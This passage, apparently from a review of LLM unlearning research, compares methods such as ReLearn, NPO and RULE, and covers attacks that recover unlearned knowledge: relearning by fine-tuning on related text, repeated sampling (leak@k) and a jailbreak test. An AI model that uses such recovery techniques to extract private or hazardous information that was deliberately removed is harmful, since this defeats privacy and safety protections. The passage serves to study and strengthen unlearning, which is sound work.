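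Cong and colleagues' human ratings are more informative, though they come from only three volunteers and 100 samples. On a scale of 1 to 3, ReLearn scored 2.67 for forgetting and 2.90 for relevance on the forget set. On the retain set, it scored only 2.07 for answer quality and 1.97 for relevance, compared with 2.76 and 2.96 for Cong and colleagues' own method. They also object to ReLearn's "generic filler". Asked how the fictitious author Elvin Mammadov had contributed to literature, the ReLearn model wrote about "the individual in question" and "cultural perspectives". Their method breaks an answer into individual facts, removes the smallest set that reveals the secret and writes a new answer from the rest, so the reply can keep the author's name and most of the sentence.

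### The case for keeping some suppression

Reverse optimization did well in the competition. The winners from Athens balanced it with plenty of retain-set training. Xu's team chose NPO over ReLearn, possibly because ReLearn would have needed a second language model to write new answers about the organisers' private documents. But the contest is weak evidence that suppression is safe, since both teams' models ended up repeating numbers.

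Li and colleagues provide better evidence. They counter the squeezing effect by sampling the answers that the model is most confident in and adding them to the forget set, which suppresses paraphrases along with the original answer. They combine this with retain-set training. On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, their combined score for forgetting and usefulness was 0.64, against 0.65 for a retrained model. Usefulness, which here includes fluency, fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. Standard NPO did nearly as well, scoring 0.63 overall and 0.70 for usefulness, but on a 1-billion-parameter model it cut usefulness from 0.71 to 0.58. Suppression therefore need not cause collapse, and the NPO models in ReLearn probably show suppression near its worst.

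In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach, sampling answers from the current model in each round of training and adding those that leak the most to the forget set. On TOFU, their model leaked almost nothing even when they drew 128 answers per question. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports evidence that NPO moves a model's behaviour in a stable direction even though it specifies only what to avoid.

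The damage in ReLearn's experiments is also narrower than the word "collapse" suggests. After gradient ascent, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, fell only from 0.190 to 0.186. A model that could no longer write sentences would have done much worse. The gibberish seems to occur mostly on questions that resemble the forget set, including the retain-set questions about similar people.

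Cong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a negative signal adds anything. They replaced the sensitive words in TOFU answers with a redaction mark. They then trained one model on the redacted answers alone and another to prefer each redacted answer to the original, which combines a positive signal with a negative one. Both models had the same data and training budget. KFR was 0.63 with the positive signal alone and 0.81 with both, while KRR fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. Redacted answers are cruder than ReLearn's, so this doesn't show that ReLearn would benefit from a negative signal, but it does suggest that teaching and suppressing are partly complementary.

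### Deliberate collapse

*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer to ReLearn, although its title sounds like a defence of what Xu and colleagues criticise. The model answers a forget-set question several times, and a reward function favours answers that share few words with the original model's answer. The model then trains on the selected answer, so every update is ordinary training towards a piece of text. After many rounds, its answers converge on something different, and "collapse" refers to this narrowing.

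Scholten and colleagues share Xu and colleagues' concern about suppression. They argue that when a model is made to forget that John Doe is a carpenter, the word "carpenter" should remain just as likely in other contexts. In Wikipedia text, NPO lowered the probability of forget-set tokens by 0.12 on average compared with a model that had never seen the forget set, and some tokens went from near certainty to zero. Their own method caused no systematic change.

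They are less concerned than Xu and colleagues about what the model writes instead. Its answers to forget-set questions tended to be refusals, inventions or gibberish, because the reward only encouraged difference from the original. They suggest that a better reward could penalise inventions and gibberish. Someone who only wants the information gone might accept the model's answers as they are, but these would often fail Xu and colleagues' standard of relevance and fluency.

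### Rewarding refusals

Xu and colleagues call for a positive training signal. Reinforcement learning can supply one without a written answer for every question, because it rewards the model's own attempts. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) first train a model on sample refusals, then reward its responses to two kinds of question. On a forget-set question about Stephen King, they reward it for refusing and for naming him. On a matching question about J.K. Rowling, they reward it for answering and for staying close to the original model's answer.

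They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with questions about real people. The score for remaining knowledge of the forget set, where lower is better, fell from 76.9 to 27.7, against 40.1 for the best suppression baseline. Naturalness, which combines readability, helpfulness and truthfulness, was 89.1 out of 100, against 72.8 for the best baseline. Retention was 73.7, slightly below the 77.6 of NPO with a KL penalty and well below the original 87.6. The paired questions were essential to retention, which fell to 23.6 when the researchers replaced them with unrelated questions that the model should also refuse. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not include ReLearn, but Cong and colleagues compared the two. In their results, ReLearn does better on TOFU, with a KFR of 0.92 against 0.62, though the problems with their table apply here too.

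Refusals and vague answers differ from what a retrained model would produce. A model that had never seen Isabella Marquez's address might invent one or say that it doesn't have it, but nothing would lead it to evade the question. Zhang, Jin and colleagues warn that unnatural answers can help an attacker by revealing that unlearning has taken place. Qiu and colleagues distinguish model editing, which sets a specific new state for the model's knowledge, from unlearning, which need not replace what it removes. ReLearn falls between the two. *Replay What Matters* (2026), a follow-up to RULE, attributes the success of both reinforcement methods to learning precise refusals "rather than directly erasing knowledge".

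## Whether unlearning must withstand attempts to recover the knowledge

A model that has learned to refuse or to answer vaguely may still hold the old information in its parameters, and someone may be able to recover it. Xu and colleagues do not think unlearning research should prioritize preventing such recovery.

### What Xu and colleagues recommend

In one paragraph of the competition report, Xu and colleagues accept three criticisms by other researchers: current methods are impractical, evaluations do not test how well unlearned models generalise, and benchmarks encourage overfitting, which creates an illusion of forgetting. They still advise against "overloading unlearning with goals like resistance to relearning attacks", and prefer robust evaluation and on-demand unlearning. They do not define on-demand unlearning, but it presumably means removing particular information on request.

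This advice is in tension with itself, because a robust evaluation would seem to need relearning, which is one of the most direct ways to find out whether forgetting is an illusion. The advice is consistent if developers treat relearning as a test rather than something unlearning must withstand. A developer could use it to measure how much of the forget set a model still holds, then decide whether that matters for how people will use the model. Xu and colleagues do not make this distinction, but they object only to making resistance to relearning a goal.

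### The case of a hosted model

Their position is strongest for a hosted model, which runs on a company's own computers and which users can reach only by sending prompts. Someone who asks the company to delete their address may only need the model to stop disclosing it. Relearning requires changing the parameters, which these users cannot do. Hu, Fu and colleagues ran some of the best-known relearning experiments. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), they assume an attacker who has the parameters or can use a service to fine-tune the model. They also suggest that filtering prompts could be a simple defence.

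This case depends on the unsettled question of whether data-protection law covers a model's parameters as well as its output. It also assumes that the company does not change the model again. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 forget how to answer biology questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 0.640 to 0.363. That accuracy rose to 0.411 after they made the model forget chemistry, and to 0.447 after physics. In most layers, the parameter changes for forgetting biology and chemistry pointed in partly opposite directions, so forgetting chemistry undid some of the forgetting of biology.

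NPO deteriorated more, with its combined score for forgetting and retention falling from 0.98 after one request to 0.17 after four. When it handled all four at once, it scored 0.94. A company that unlearns on demand, as Xu and colleagues recommend, would handle requests one after another. Its unlearning would therefore need to withstand some further training even if no attacker tampered with the model.

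### What further training brings back

Hu and colleagues tested whether training on related but harmless text could restore knowledge a model had unlearned. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors. They then trained it on questions and answers about the same authors, leaving out every mention of one book by each. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time, but longer unlearning made recovery harder.

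They also tested unlearning on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. GPT-4 rated a model's answers from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent cut this to 1.27, but then training on general background text raised it to 6.2. NPO cut the score to 1.29, and the same training raised it to 4.97.

A simpler experiment suggests why this happens. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", with no example containing "Mark". The model went back to producing the pair in every test when it had appeared seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once. Gradient ascent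 and NPO can leave the association between two parts of a text in place, so that restoring the first part brings back the second.

### Uncovering old knowledge or teaching it again

The main objection to such experiments is that further training may teach the model the answers instead of uncovering what it already knew. Leaving the answers out of the training text only partly solves this, because a model can sometimes infer an answer from related facts. A stronger control is to give the same training to a model that never learned the information.

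Hu and colleagues did this for passages from a Harry Potter novel. They used a version of ROUGE-L to measure how closely a model's continuation matched the original text. A model that had memorised the passages scored 0.84. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.19 and NPO to 0.03. Training on general facts about the main characters, with none of the novel's text, then raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.72. A model that had not memorised the passages scored 0.145 before the same training and 0.141 after. The unlearned models therefore cannot have learned the wording from the facts, and most of it must have survived unlearning. In the tests on the missing TOFU titles and the pairs of names, the same control scored 0% before and after.

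The WMDP results are less conclusive. Hu and colleagues did not run this control on WMDP, and doing so would be difficult because the model learned the knowledge somewhere in its original training. The relearned score of 6.2 was also slightly above the original 5.92, so the background text may have taught the model something or made it more likely to answer. In a separate multiple-choice test, accuracy was 24.7% after gradient ascent, 25.1% after further training on gibberish and 47.8% after further training on relevant text, which rules out the possibility that training on any text at all revives the knowledge.

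Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), from the same university, made the relevance of the retraining text part of a benchmark called BLUR. They trained unlearned models on three kinds of text that did not contain the answers, then measured word overlap with the original model's answers. When NPO was used to unlearn WMDP, overlap was 0.08 after unlearning. It rose to 0.26 after training on closely related text, 0.17 after general college biology and 0.15 after meaningless Latin filler. Filler cannot teach biology, but it may help a damaged model write normally again, which would raise the overlap without recovering any facts. On questions about famous people, filler slightly lowered the overlap.

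Wu and colleagues' relearning test is more open to the objection. They made models forget questions on how genes produce traits, then trained them on questions about heredity and biological classification. With most methods, accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from below 0.4, close to the 0.35 expected from guessing, to above 0.45 after one pass over the data and about 0.5 after five. Wu and colleagues conclude that these methods hide knowledge without erasing it. But heredity is close enough to the forgotten topic that training on it could teach the models some of the answers. Accuracy also rose on the retain set, which covered language and social science, so the models may have just got better at answering such questions.

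The control with an unexposed model also suggests that it is fair to require an unlearned model to regain the information no faster than a model retrained without the forget set would acquire it. Total immunity is more than the ideal requires, because even the retrained model would learn the forget set if trained on it. Resistance to relearning, by this standard, follows from the goal of matching the retrained model, which Xu and colleagues name as the ideal in *ReLearn*.

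### Training for resistance

The work that Xu and colleagues cite as an example of overloading is Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. Its method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), prepares for relearning during unlearning. Let θ be the model's parameters and δ a change to them of size at most ρ, a small number that the developer chooses. The objective is:

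minimise over θ: (the largest forget loss at θ + δ for any allowed δ) + λ × retain-set loss at θ

A low forget loss means good forgetting, and λ sets the weight of retention. At each step, the method estimates which small change would most undo the forgetting, then adjusts the model so that the forgetting would survive that change. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after one pass of training on different numbers of forget-set examples. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

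| Method | MMLU | No relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

SAM slows recovery but does not stop it. The retraining examples come from the forget set, so a model that had never seen them might also have learned from them. However, Fan and colleagues found that SAM also helped when they retrained on news articles, maths problems or film reviews, none of which teach biology.

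Wu and colleagues insert a projection after certain layers, which deletes selected directions from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Applying the same projection twice has no further effect, so later unlearning requests do not undo earlier ones. After five passes of relearning, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 0.383. But the method trains only the projections and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The knowledge is still stored in those parameters, so a model can pass a relearning test without having lost it.

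In Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the researchers looked for the cause of the weakness in the activations. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation in activations between pieces of text. Existing methods mostly change the model along these directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change. For a direction with variance σ², the share that relearning reverses after T steps is roughly:

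1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where c is a constant. If some amount of training reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the forgetting into the minor ones.

Xiao and colleagues split the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible. They unlearned both, retrained on one and tested on the other. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 57.6%. A method called MLP Breaking, which disrupts activations, cut this to 27.3%, but retraining brought it back to 55.8%. Targeting minor directions alone barely helped, as accuracy still returned to 52.0%. When they added an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the parameter updates, retraining raised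 accuracy only from 25.9% to 31.6%.

With the earlier technique alone, accuracy rose 17.0 points, from 20.2% to 37.2%, compared with 5.7 points when the paper's addition was used. This threefold difference may overstate the addition's benefit, because 20.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and part of the larger rise may be a return to guessing. The final accuracies differ by only 5.6 points. A fair comparison would start both models at the same accuracy.

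These results weaken the argument that requiring resistance demands too much of unlearning. SAM lowered the MMLU score by 0.02, and Xiao and colleagues' most resistant model scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% originally. Resistance is also essential when a developer publishes the parameters, since anyone can then train the model further. It is less necessary for a hosted model, but users still have ways to recover information without training it.

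### Recovery without training

Most unlearning tests look at one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token. Deployed models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who repeats a question gets different answers. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak in 20 answers is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

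Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. In the TOFU results below, an answer scores 1 if it implies the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
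| Reisizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

NPO's 0.745 with 128 attempts is a less serious failure than it looks, because the retrained model reached 0.622 without ever seeing the forget set. A model can guess many answers in that many attempts. In another test, one question was which number would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel in Poland. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, in at least one of 64 attempts, but a user who did not already know the answer could not have told which attempt was right. The excess over the retrained model's score is a better measure of remaining knowledge than the raw score. For NPO, it is 0.037 with one answer and 0.123 with 128. By the same comparison, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method suppresses correct answers far more than retraining would. That may suit someone who only wants the answers suppressed, but the model does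 not behave as if it had never seen the data.

The company running a hosted model can also reduce the risk. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the model to the few most likely tokens at each step, leakage on TOFU barely rose as the number of answers increased. This works only if users cannot change the setting.

Probing tests for knowledge in a model's activations instead of its answers. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a fact from the activations. Xu and colleagues mention in *ReLearn* that the WMDP team probed every layer to check its unlearning. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information from which a classifier can work out the fact, but not that the model can use that information in an answer. The probe may also have learned the pattern from its own training examples. Running the same probe on a model that never saw the data helps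 to separate these possibilities. A failed probe does not prove that the fact was removed, because the model may store it in a form that the probe cannot read.

### What ReLearn's own tests show

The robustness tests in *ReLearn* change the number format or the prompt, but do not train the model further. In one test, Xu and colleagues switched the parameters from float16 to bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant digits. KFR, their measure of facts lost, fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO, the two baselines, and rose by 1.4% for ReLearn. In the other, they used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. KFR fell by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO, and rose by 6.9% for ReLearn.

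The baselines leaked some private information, which supports Xu and colleagues' view that the baselines' forgetting is fragile. But ReLearn's advantage is partly due to the methods' different starting scores. In the main results on the same dataset, gradient ascent had a KFR of 1.00, which could only fall, while ReLearn had 0.88. If the same starting values apply here, both ended at about 0.95 under the jailbreak and 0.90 after the format change. ReLearn's rise under the jailbreak also need not mean deeper forgetting, since an off-topic answer names fewer of the expected facts. The test also covers only one jailbreak.

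Xu and colleagues gave the models a question about the mailing address of a fictional man, Carlos Rivera. They then translated each layer's activations at the last position into that layer's top-ranked words. In the original model, these included "address" and part of the answer, "Colomb". In the ReLearn model, the top-ranked words in the middle and later layers included "located", "address" and "Carlos", but not the answer. In the NPO model, they included "address" before the 20th layer and then only "at". This helps illustrate how NPO's output breaks down, but it covers only one position in one prompt. The test also did not use a trained probe, and a fact can be present in the activations without being among the top-ranked words.

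Their last analysis maps the strongest connections inside the models. At a lower threshold, ReLearn had fewer connections involving sensitive entities than the other models. At a higher threshold, the original and ReLearn models had none, while gradient ascent and NPO had strengthened connections tied to particular question patterns. Xu and colleagues infer that ReLearn weakens the associations around an entity. If so, ReLearn might resist relearning better than NPO, because Hu and colleagues' experiment with names suggests that relearning works through such associations. But a weak connection can still carry information, and these analyses do not test whether ReLearn removed the knowledge from the parameters.

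ReLearn may not withstand attempts to recover the knowledge, because it trains only an adapter, and Hu and colleagues consider adapter-based unlearning especially easy to reverse. Their WMDP scores only weakly support this. NPO recovered to 5.08 with an adapter and 4.97 without one, while gradient ascent recovered to 5.2 with an adapter and 6.2 without one.

Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to ReLearn because it uses positive optimization, though a cruder form. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on Harry Potter text, then trained it to forget that text by using a version with generic alternatives in place of the distinctive words. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then trained it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and it answered "Hermione Granger"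 again. After light unlearning, this kind of recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time.
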